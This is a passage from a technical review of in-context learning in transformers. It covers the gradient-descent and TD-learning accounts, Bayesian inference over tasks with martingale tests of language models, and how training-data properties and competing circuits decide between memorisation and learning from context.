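Shen and colleagues argue that the regression results provide little evidence about language models. The networks in those experiments were trained on sequences of solved problems from one narrow family and tested on the same family, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The constructed weights are also much sparser than real ones. At the size of LLaMa-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero. The factor η/n is another problem, because n, the number of examples, changes from prompt to prompt, and the factor becomes infinite when there are no examples. The weights of GPT-J, another open model, also kept changing late in training while its in-context learning stayed about the same, so the ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

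They then compared in-context learning directly with ordinary gradient descent. LLaMa-7B received one to eight examples from each of four classification datasets, either in its prompt or as training data. For gradient descent, they fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, which was their best guess at where an implicit model might be. They compared accuracy and the model's ten most likely next tokens.

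In-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning with the same few examples. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model labelled 42% of news articles correctly, and it needed 512 to reach 69%. On the other three datasets, its accuracy rose from 36–49% to 65–75% with the same increase in examples. Switching from prompting to fine-tuning also changed the ten most likely tokens more than reordering the examples in a prompt did.

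Shen and colleagues also based an argument on the order of examples. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order doesn't affect the result. But when the researchers shuffled eight examples in LLaMa-7B's prompt, its answers changed, and they changed more than the results of training methods that process examples in sequence did.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on it, but weaker evidence against the idea that some layers run an algorithm on an implicit model. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the implicit guess exists only in the activations and the value matrix never changes, so fine-tuning one layer's value matrix on the model's own prediction loss is a different operation. The argument from order is also incomplete, because in a transformer with a causal mask, an early example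 can draw only on the examples before it. Several layers of gradient steps under this restriction can give different answers for different orders, though this alone is unlikely to produce all the sensitivity Shen and colleagues measured. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model for an implicit learner, and that a claim restricted to certain tasks might still hold.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reached a compatible conclusion after rechecking the main positive result for language models. Damai Dai and others had reported that prompting and fine-tuning shift a GPT-style model's attention outputs in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues found that the measure partly explained this result, because a normalisation step could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. On a corrected measure,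 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, a trained model with 1.3 billion weights scored 0.05 on a set of film reviews, while the same network scored 0.09 before any training. An untrained network cannot learn in context, so similarity at that level is not evidence of a learning algorithm.

They also pointed out that fine-tuning sends error signals backwards from the last layer, while each layer of a model reading a prompt can use only what earlier layers have computed. When they changed gradient descent to fit this constraint, by having each layer make its own prediction and correct itself, the average similarity over six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17. This is consistent with some layer-by-layer procedure, but the scores are still low.

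### Context as a change of weights

A more recent result sounds like a revival of the gradient account, but it makes a different claim. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer layer is identical to the effect of a certain change in the weights of its MLP. Let a be the attention output for the final token on its own, and a + δ the output when the context is present. If W is the first weight matrix of the MLP, the change is

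ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / |a|².

Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives W(a + δ), so the MLP receives the same thing either way. For example, suppose W is the single number 2 and the context raises the attention output from 1 to 1.5, so that their product is 3. Without the context, a weight of 3 would give the same product, so the context acts like an increase of 1 in the weight.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the proof to every position and layer, and to the rescaling steps in real transformers. The result is exact and applies to architectures much closer to real ones than linear attention is. But it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it cannot explain why a trained model learns from examples and an untrained one doesn't. The equivalent change also depends on the token. If the context lowered another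 token's output from 1 to 0.5, the equivalent change would be −1.

Dherin and colleagues say that the computer never carries out this weight change. They also show that adding context tokens one at a time produces a sequence of changes that can be written as gradient descent, but they note that this is true of any sequence of weight changes. Their result is a claim about learning only when the error that the gradient descent would reduce matters for the task. They prove that it does for linear attention with suitably chosen weights, where their result reduces to von Oswald and colleagues' single gradient descent step.

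### Learning from rewards

In regression, every example comes with its correct answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the learner gets only rewards. An early event may also matter because of a reward that arrives much later, and the bandit rule from the first section cannot pass credit back to earlier events.

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, adds this. It estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Describe each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), and estimate its value as w · φ(s). After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward R, the learner updates

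w ← w + α [R + γ w · φ(s′) − w · φ(s)] φ(s),

where α is the learning rate. The part in square brackets is the TD error. It is positive if the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is better than expected. With γ = 0 and one separate entry in w for each slot machine, this becomes the bandit rule again.

Suppose state A leads to B with no reward, B leads to the end with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. All values start at 0 and α is 1. The first pass over these two events raises the value of B to 1 but leaves A at 0, because B's value was still 0 when A was updated. The second pass raises A to 0.9, so the reward now affects the value of the state one step earlier.

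Jiuqi Wang and others, in a paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, proved that a linear transformer with particular weights makes one such pass per layer. Each column of the prompt holds a state, its discounted successor and the reward. After layer l, the implicit guess is

w_{l+1} = w_l + Σ [Rᵢ + γ w_l · φ(sᵢ′) − w_l · φ(sᵢ)] φ(sᵢ).

The mechanism is close to the one for regression. Each layer replaces the rewards in the prompt with the remaining TD errors, which the next layer works on, without storing w. The weights that implement this also appeared when the researchers trained a transformer to predict values across many random environments. They could only partly explain why. They proved for a single layer that once training enters a certain set of weights, which includes the TD solution, it stays there on average. The set also contains other solutions, and they did not show that training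 always reaches the set.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves that, for a transformer that repeats the same layer, the TD weights become one of the best possible solutions to the training problem as the number of repetitions grows without limit. In experiments with 30 repetitions, training produced the TD pattern of weights with a little noise, even when the network was trained on observed total rewards rather than with TD learning. The network had therefore not simply copied the algorithm that trained it. The proof does not show that training must reach these weights, and it assumes that many of the weights are already zero and that the prompt lists every state with its expected successor.

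Two papers from 2026 remove some of these restrictions. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, put the softmax back. With suitable weights, each layer then changes a state's value by a weighted average of the TD errors in the prompt, giving more weight to errors from similar states:

v(s) ← v(s) + α Σ K(sᵢ, s) × (TD error at sᵢ),

where K is the proportion of attention that s gives to sᵢ. They proved that these weights, too, are among the best solutions to a training problem, and that the estimates improve with depth under one condition. At γ = 0.9, each state must put more than 95% of its attention on earlier visits to that same state. The guarantee thus covers something close to a lookup table, with little sharing between similar states.

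*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) showed that one linear layer is enough if the network can write out intermediate results. The layer appends its current guess for w to the prompt, reads the longer prompt, and produces the next guess. The error shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a floor that depends on how much experience the prompt contains. The required weights are again among the best solutions in training. The "thoughts" are lists of numbers in a fixed format, so this is still quite different from a language model reasoning in words, although researchers have found signals resembling TD errors inside a Llama model.

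Like the Bayesian bandit rule, all these rules use the same learning rate for positive and negative errors. A network with MLPs could treat the two differently, but the proofs do not cover that case. The proofs also cover only predicting values under a fixed policy, whereas a bandit player has to choose its actions.

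## Third explanation: Bayesian inference over tasks

Researchers who favour a Bayesian explanation start from the training objective rather than from a proposed mechanism inside the network, such as induction heads or gradient steps. They work out how the best possible predictor would behave on the training data, and argue that a well-trained network must behave in nearly the same way, whatever mechanism it uses.

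### The best predictor when the task is hidden

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. To make a training sequence, someone draws a coin at random, flips it three times and writes down the results, but not which kind of coin it was. Before each flip, a network gives a probability q of heads. Its loss is −ln q if the coin lands heads and −ln(1 − q) if it lands tails, which is the log loss used to train language models.

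In 1,000 typical sequences, the first two flips and the third come out like this:

| Coin | First two flips heads | All three heads |
|---|---|---|
| 80% heads | 320 | 256 |
| 20% heads | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 340 | 260 |

The network receives the same input in all 340 cases that begin with two heads, so it must give the same probability q of heads for each. Its total loss on the third flip is −260 ln q − 80 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 260/340, or about 76.5%, where the average loss is 0.546. Answering 80%, as if the coin were certain to be the one that favors heads, raises the average loss slightly to 0.549, and answering 99% doubles it to 1.09.

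Bayes' rule gives the same number. Two heads are 16 times as probable with the first kind of coin (0.64 against 0.04), so the probability of holding that kind is now 16/17. Averaging the two coins' predictions with these probabilities as weights gives the posterior predictive, 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 0.765. The network can arrive at this average just by being trained to a low loss on sequences whose source is hidden.

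Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, used this standard piece of statistics to explain what meta-learning produces. Let P(τ) be the probability of drawing task τ, and P(x | τ) the probability that this task generates the sequence x. The training sequences then follow the mixture

P(x) = Σ P(τ) P(x | τ), summing over all tasks.

If the network gives each sequence the probability q(x), its expected loss is −Σ P(x) log q(x). This is higher than the loss of a predictor that uses P itself by

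Σ P(x) log [P(x) / q(x)].

That quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q = P. So the best predictor is the mixture, and its prediction for the next item is

P(next | past) = Σ P(τ | past) P(next | τ, past).

Each task contributes its own prediction in proportion to how probable the task is given the data so far. Those proportions change as the sequence goes on, while the network's weights stay fixed. The task distribution used in training acts as the prior.

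Ortega and colleagues also trained a recurrent network of 20 units on sequences of ten flips, using coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), the same rule as for a slot machine with a uniform prior. It depends only on the numbers of heads and flips so far, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" should leave the network in the same state. When they projected the network's internal states onto two dimensions, they found a lattice much like the one a table of counts would form.

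### What the guarantee requires

The network must be able to represent the posterior predictive, which requires enough memory to store the information about the task contained in past observations. Training must also reach the minimum of the loss, and the new task must come from the training distribution. If any of these conditions fails, the network may still learn well in context, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

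Reaching the minimum loss does not guarantee that a network infers tasks, because real training uses a finite set of sequences. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that the loss on such a set is lowest when the network reproduces the frequencies of the sequences in it, provided that it can represent them. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore minimise the loss by memorising the set. Whether it infers tasks instead depends partly on how many different tasks it trains on, which the next section covers.

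The requirement about new tasks limits what prompting can do. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on coins with uniformly random biases, then searched for prompts that would make the networks predict well on a particular target. In principle, a prompt can do this for a single coin with 20% heads, because a long run of suitable flips concentrates the posterior on that bias. Flips can't do the same for the bag of 20% and 80% coins, because the best predictor must treat both biases as possible until it sees the new coin, and a long prompt leaves the posterior with only one peak. In the experiments, prompts made of arbitrary vectors instead of flips didn't overcome this limit either, but changing the weights could.

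Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may fall short of the ideal because of limited data, limited capacity or unfamiliar inputs, but they expect better models to come closer to it. Their expectation concerns prediction. An agent trained for reward has a different optimum, because its choices also determine what it observes.

### From coins to documents

Ordinary text isn't divided into labelled tasks, so it's unclear what the hidden coin would be. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), it is a concept that runs through a whole document. For instance, a short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that infers early on that the text is a biography can predict the rest better. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie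 was", the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish".

But this prompt differs from an ordinary biography, which would follow "German" with Einstein's occupation, not with Gandhi. Prompts therefore violate the requirement that test sequences come from the training distribution. Xie and colleagues' main contribution is to prove that inference can succeed anyway. They model each document with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes with fixed probabilities and each state emits a token. The concept sets these probabilities.

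The condition compares the average evidence that an example provides for the right concept over a rival with a bound on how much the unnatural joins between examples can mislead the model. Suppose a typical example is four times as probable under the right concept as under the rival, while each join could favour the rival by a factor of up to two. The right concept then gains at least a factor of two per example, or about 1,000 after ten examples. If each join could favour the rival by a factor of five, the guarantee would no longer apply. When the condition holds for every rival, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because each contains more evidence but only one join.

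The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, that this distribution included the prompt's concept, and that every transition between hidden states is possible under that concept. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic documents covering five concepts and totaling about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept, when their transitions were random, and when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

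The theory does not account for some other results. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out documents, but the 16-layer model answered 85% of prompts correctly and the 12-layer model 81%. A theory based only on the training distribution cannot explain that difference. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

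Five concepts are also far fewer than the tasks people give to language models. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) keeps the idea of inferring a hidden process but treats that process as built from reusable parts, as sentences are. This helps explain how a model could handle a new combination of familiar operations. In Xie and colleagues' proof, the model picks one item from a fixed list, which does not allow for new combinations.

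### Random labels and flipped labels

In 2022, Sewon Min and others replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones and found that accuracy often fell very little. As Ott summarizes it, the format of a prompt often matters more than whether its examples are correct. The result fits the idea that a model can already classify film reviews, for example, and uses the prompt only to identify the task.

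Flipped labels are a harder test because the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In the 2023 experiment by Jerry Wei and others, larger models could follow the flipped labels, but smaller ones mostly could not. A small calculation shows why random labels cannot reveal this ability. Suppose a model's prior covers only two tasks, labelling reviews in the usual way and labelling them in reverse, with odds of 99 to 1 for the usual way. Under either task, the model assigns a 90% probability to each example having the right label for that task.

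Each flipped example then favours the reverse task by 9 to 1. After two, the odds still slightly favour the usual task, 99 to 81. After three, they favour the reverse task, 729 to 99, and the model switches. If eight labels are random and four happen to be right, the evidence cancels and the odds stay at 99 to 1 for the usual task. The same learner therefore switches tasks when the labels are flipped but not when they are random.

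At prior odds of a million to one, the learner would need seven flipped examples to switch. So a small model that sticks to the usual labels may have a very strong prior, may be bad at using the pairing of texts and labels, or may not include reversal among the tasks it considers. Its answers alone don't show which. A model that follows the flip is using the pairing, but it could still be applying its old concept of a positive review with the label names swapped. Results with the arbitrary labels in Pan and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of learning, since the usual meanings help less there.

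Results from larger models therefore suggest that Min's finding applies to certain models and tasks rather than to in-context learning in general. The harder question for newer models is whether they can learn substantial new material from a prompt, as CL-bench requires.

### Earlier tasks in the same prompt

A prompt can also contain several complete tasks, one after another. Julian Coda-Forno and others tried this with GPT-3 in 2023, using regression problems and two-armed bandits, and found that the model learned a task better when it came after others of the same kind. They called this meta-in-context learning. The earlier tasks also shifted the model's expectations about a new task before it had seen any data from that task.

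A Bayesian does this if it is uncertain about the task distribution as well as the task. If all the slot machines in earlier games paid out about 80% of the time, a sensible prior for the next machine might be equivalent to having already seen eight wins and two losses on it. A loss on the first pull would lower the estimate from 80% to 8/11, or 73%. Under the uniform prior, the same loss would lower it from 50% to 33%. A comparison between a language model and a trained agent can therefore be misleading if the prompt includes earlier games but the agent starts each game afresh, because the two may have different priors even if they update in the same way.

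### A test that works for any prior

With enough freedom to choose a prior, researchers can make a great deal of behaviour look Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a property that does not depend on the prior. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian's prediction for the next flip must equal its prediction for any later one:

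P(flip n + 1 is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n + k is heads | first n flips), for every k ≥ 1.

A Bayesian may change its mind as data arrives, but it cannot expect to change it in a particular direction. This is called the martingale property. For example, with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, the probability of heads after one head is 2/3. If the next flip is heads, the estimate rises to 3/4, and if it's tails, it falls to 1/2. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the current estimate. A model without this property can shift its own predictions just by generating imaginary data, which Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination.

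The property has a direct consequence for asymmetric updating. Let p be the predicted probability of a win. Suppose a win moves p by a fraction a of the prediction error, and a loss moves it by a fraction b. The expected change is

p × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × bp = p(1 − p)(a − b),

which is zero only if a = b, unless p is already 0 or 1. For repeated pulls of one machine with a fixed payout probability, no prior can justify different learning rates for wins and losses. (This applies to predictions, which a player's choices reveal only indirectly.)

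Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 outcomes from a coin with 30%, 50% or 70% heads and had them generate many continuations. They compared statistics of these continuations with the range expected from a Bayesian learner. Over 25 further outcomes, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further outcomes, the models fell outside it more often. They also deviated from Bayesian behavior on numbers drawn from a bell curve and on made-up patient records. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian learner's would.

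Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. That seems right for exact inference on exchangeable data, but the long continuations are weaker evidence against approximate inference because small errors accumulate, as the researchers recognise in general terms. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step will do so in 22% of runs with 25 steps and 63% of runs with 100. The models may also not treat the data as exchangeable, since order nearly always matters in ordinary text.

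Passing the martingale test isn't sufficient either. A learner with a constant learning rate of 1/2 passes it, since its rate is the same for wins and losses, but its estimate depends on their order. From 1/2, a win followed by a loss takes the estimate to 3/8, while a loss followed by a win takes it to 5/8. A learner that counts every win twice and predicts (2 × wins + 1)/(2 × wins + losses + 2) ignores order but fails the martingale test, because its estimate starts at 1/2 and is on average 13/24 after one pull. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) similarly points out that designing a network to ignore the order of its context does not guarantee the martingale property.

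### How far from Bayesian?

Later work has mostly measured how far models deviate from Bayesian inference. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that open language models assign too high a probability to heads before they are shown any flips. For models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), stating that the coin was biased hardly changed the predictions. Showing them flips improved the predictions much more, but even 100 flips did not fully correct them.

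The researchers then used a coin that switched from 75% to 25% heads halfway through 100 flips. The ordinary Bayesian rule fitted the models' predictions poorly. It fitted much better, and in some cases almost perfectly, when the researchers multiplied the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. The best γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. With a fixed γ, the learning rate settles at 1 − γ, so the first model would end up moving its estimate by about 12% of each prediction error and the second by about 53%. The second model's memory is equivalent to only about two flips.

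Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations to poor priors rather than poor updating. The low values of γ make this hard to accept fully, because forgetting is part of updating. Discounting old flips is reasonable if the coin may have changed, as this one had, but it discards evidence if the coin's bias is fixed.

A more direct reply to Falck came from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how much it costs in log loss. After 256 binary outcomes, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B cost 0.020 bits more per outcome than a Bayesian's, and those of Qwen2.5-14B cost 0.011 bits more. A fair coin flip costs one bit, so these are small losses. (The scores mix in 1% of a uniform guess, which protects the models from very large penalties.)

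With that much data, however, almost any sensible learner makes nearly the same predictions as a Bayesian one. Their predictions differ more after only a few examples. A predictor that repeats the observed frequencies assigns zero probability to a symbol it hasn't seen, whereas the Qwen models assign it some probability. After one example in a task with four symbols, the 7B model's predictions were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to those of the frequency rule. Chlon and colleagues found no consistent difference when they used add-one smoothing in place of the frequency rule, but add-one smoothing is itself Bayesian inference with a uniform prior.

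They traced much of the order effect to the signals that mark each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, the variation due to order in Qwen2.5-7B fell by a factor of about 21, though the loss rose slightly. The same change made predictions much worse in another task, where the first example mattered more than the rest. The sensitivity to position that violates exchangeability is therefore also useful for text in which order matters.

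A model's predictions also depend on how the evidence is presented. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models up to 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. The seven included Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes as in Chlon's study. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The predictions were visibly different, especially for small models, when the flips all came in one prompt.

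Samanta and colleagues also had the models infer which of four types of user had produced a series of film ratings, and then predict that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but did not reliably make better predictions from it. In the posterior predictive formula, they got better at estimating P(τ | past), but did not improve correspondingly at averaging over tasks.

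Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. This result is more favourable to the Bayesian explanation than Falck's, but Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The model also receives no new evidence, so the test measures whether its beliefs are coherent and gives little information about how it learns.

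### Teaching a model to update

Further training might help a language model that does not update well by default. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Linlu Qiu and others used a task in which an assistant repeatedly recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know. The user reveals the right choice at the end of each round. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a prior over possible preferences and updates it after every round. The language models they tested did not improve with more rounds as the Bayesian assistant did.

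The researchers then fine-tuned some models to imitate an oracle that always recommended the right flight, and others to imitate the Bayesian assistant, including its early mistakes. Imitating the Bayesian assistant worked better, probably because its guesses were based on the evidence so far, whereas the oracle used information that the model cannot have in the first round. The improvement also carried over to other recommendation tasks, so the models had probably learned more than a set of facts about flights.

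Two later papers build on this idea. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares the probabilities that Qiu's models give to the three flights with those of the exact Bayesian policy. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to write out the teacher's beliefs before acting on them. In a film task, the model lists the estimated value of every candidate and then recommends the one with the highest value. The teacher also chooses which questions to ask by how much information the answers are expected to provide.

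Such training gives a language model roughly what a trained agent gets from the start, namely a known set of tasks and a known ideal. Its success indicates that these networks can update much better than they do by default, but is not evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches them to do so.

### Many ways to compute the same prediction

The Bayesian explanation specifies a function from past data to predictions, but a network can compute the same function in different ways. For the bag of two coins, the odds that the coin is the 80% kind are 4^(heads − tails) to 1. One network could track heads minus tails as a single number. Another could count heads and tails separately and then combine the counts. A third might store the prediction and adjust it after every flip. All three would make identical predictions, so all three would pass every test of Bayesian behaviour. Ortega and colleagues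 note that even networks with the same architecture can end up with different internal states if their training starts from different weights.

The function does not require a transformer either. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks, which had no attention and therefore no induction heads, learned in context more accurately than transformers did. The earlier explanations therefore describe ways a network might carry out Bayesian inference, rather than alternatives to it. On noiseless regression, for instance, a network could reach the Bayesian prediction by gradient descent, Newton's method or some other method.

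Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to find out which computation it uses. Chlon and colleagues could read the number of flips and the count of one outcome almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. They then ran the model on pairs of prompts with different counts and copied a small part of the activations from one run into the other. In a late layer, this restored about 85% of the difference in the model's predictions, while copying random parts of the same size restored none. The model therefore seems to use an internal record of the counts, as a Bayesian would, but the experiment doesn't show how earlier layers build that record or how later layers turn it into a probability.

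## What training must contain for in-context learning to appear and last

The Bayesian explanation identifies the best predictor for a given set of training data, but a network can often predict the same data well in more than one way. If an item has the same label every time it appears in training, the network can store that label in its weights and ignore the examples in the context. Whether it learns to use the context instead depends largely on the training data.

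Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on data where both strategies work. They used Omniglot, which has about 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, then a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept its label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth drawing appeared three times among the first eight. Another character appeared three times too, so repeating the most common label would not work. In the other sequences, the researchers picked the characters at random.

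They then used one test for each strategy:

- To test learning from context, they showed four drawings each of two characters that were not in the training data, labelled 0 and 1 at random. The weights hold no labels for these characters, so only the context can raise accuracy above 50%.
- To test storage in the weights, they used familiar characters with their usual labels, but none of the eight examples matched the last drawing. Guessing would succeed about once in 1,600 tries.

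A higher share of bursty sequences improved the first score and lowered the second. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, made each character rarer and had the same effect. Learning from context also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, and when its drawings varied more. These changes make stored labels less useful or harder to learn. They also make the data more like text, where a rare name may appear five times on one page and then not for another thousand pages, and where a word can change meaning between passages.

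Language models learn from context and also store a great deal of information, whereas most of these networks did only one or the other. A network could do both when the characters' frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the character ranked r is proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common. At this value, the network stored the labels of the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. With a much larger α, it lost the ability to learn from context.

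Recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the context test. This can't be a general rule, since recurrent networks outperformed transformers on Xie and colleagues' synthetic documents. Chan's task requires matching one drawing to another several positions back, which may suit attention particularly well.

### How many tasks are enough

A network can also use its context and still fail on anything new. Suppose it has trained only on the two coins from the previous section, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time, and a new coin gives 60 heads in 100 flips. A predictor whose prior includes only the two training coins will assign almost all its probability to the 80% coin and predict 80%. A predictor with a uniform prior will predict 61/102, or about 60%. On the training coins, however, the first predictor is better. After eight heads in ten flips of the 80% coin, it predicts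 almost exactly 80%, while the second predicts 75%. Researchers call the first predictor memorising and the second generalising, although both learn something from the flips.

Garg and colleagues had found that 10,000 regression rules were enough for a transformer to learn new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number systematically. They drew M rules, each a list w of eight random numbers, and used only those in training. Every sequence gave up to 16 noisy examples of one rule. The memorising predictor averages the M stored rules, giving rule i a weight proportional to

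exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the sum runs over the examples so far. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with the guess pulled towards zero to allow for noise.

With up to about 64 rules, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new rules. As the number of rules grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. To find where the behaviour changed, the researchers trained on more sequences without adding rules. The extra training encouraged memorisation when there were fewer rules, but somewhere between 2^14 and 2^15 rules (16,384 and 32,768) the effect reversed, and more training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. It then performed almost optimally on rules it had never seen, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

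The threshold of 2^14 rules changes with the model, the length of the lists and the training settings. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2^11 and 2^12 rules. In larger networks, it roughly doubled when the lists doubled in length, a small increase compared with the growth in the number of possible rules. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) reports a similar split at around 6,000 tasks, using tasks made from images of digits. Near that point, runs that differed only in their random seed could end up on either side, and almost none ended in between.

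### Four strategies in one small network

Gibson and colleagues, whose statistical induction head appeared in an earlier section, worked out what such a network computes on each side of the threshold. Their data came from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew K tables before training, generated all the training sequences from them, and tested generalisation on sequences from new tables. The network, a two-layer transformer with attention and an MLP in each layer, learned one of four strategies depending on K and the length of training.

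| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Count how often each state has occurred | First attention layer averages over the whole sequence; first MLP turns the frequencies into a prediction |
| Count what has followed the current state | Statistical induction head |
| Recognise the chain from the frequencies of its states, then use its stored table | First attention layer averages as above; the two MLPs combine the result with the current state to retrieve the table |
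| Recognise the chain from pairs of neighbouring states, then use its stored table | Encode, pool and decode |

Counting successors is the best strategy for a new chain, and recognising the chain from pairs is the best for a training chain. The circuit for the latter works like this:

1. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position, and the first MLP encodes the pair as a vector λ(previous, current).
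2. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the sequence and averages these vectors into one: φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
3. The second MLP takes φ and the current state, and produces probabilities for the next state.

The first MLP is essential because the encoding must be nonlinear. The sequence ABABA alternates and AABBA doesn't, but across the four pairs of consecutive states in each, A and B both appear twice in first place and twice in second. If λ added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, its average over the pairs would be the same for both sequences.

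The average φ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues took it from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's table. A simple readout of φ recovered the probability of each stored chain better than it recovered the transition frequencies. Hendel and colleagues had not explained how examples produce a task vector in a language model. Gibson and colleagues give one complete explanation for a small network.

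But a task vector isn't always a sign of memorisation. The researchers trained a simplified network that could not form an induction head. When K was very large and φ had at least about 100 dimensions, enough for every entry of a ten-by-ten table, this network did nearly as well on new chains as counting successors would. It had learned to compute the prediction from φ instead of looking up a stored table.

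### Competition between circuits, and limited capacity

Every network began by counting states. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise each chain by how often its states occurred, and gradually moved on to using the frequencies of pairs of states. They never learned to handle new chains. Networks trained on more chains than that switched abruptly from counting states to counting how often each state followed another.

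The switch is abrupt because an induction head needs both attention to the previous state in the first layer (with strength δ) and matching in the second (with strength β). Near the starting point, the main benefit comes from the product βδ, so neither helps much without the other. The product is also positive when both are negative, which is the wrong direction. Gibson and colleagues showed that two weak regularities in the data push both strengths up from zero. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which makes the previous state useful even without matching. When they removed this regularity in a simplified network, δ grew with the square of training time, as their theory predicted, instead of in proportion to it.

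The time this takes does not depend on K, whereas memorising takes longer with more chains. The threshold at 94 is therefore the result of a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions,

θ × p_a + (1 − θ) × p_b,

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities they give to the state that actually comes next. Training raises θ when p_a is larger. But θ also multiplies the training signal that circuit a receives, and 1 − θ multiplies the signal for b. Once θ reaches 0.9, circuit b improves slowly, even if it would eventually have predicted better. An early lead can thus decide which strategy the network adopts. Among 64 runs with 94 chains, the induction head either formed quickly or did not form at all.

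Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention, without changing the architecture or the data, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold.

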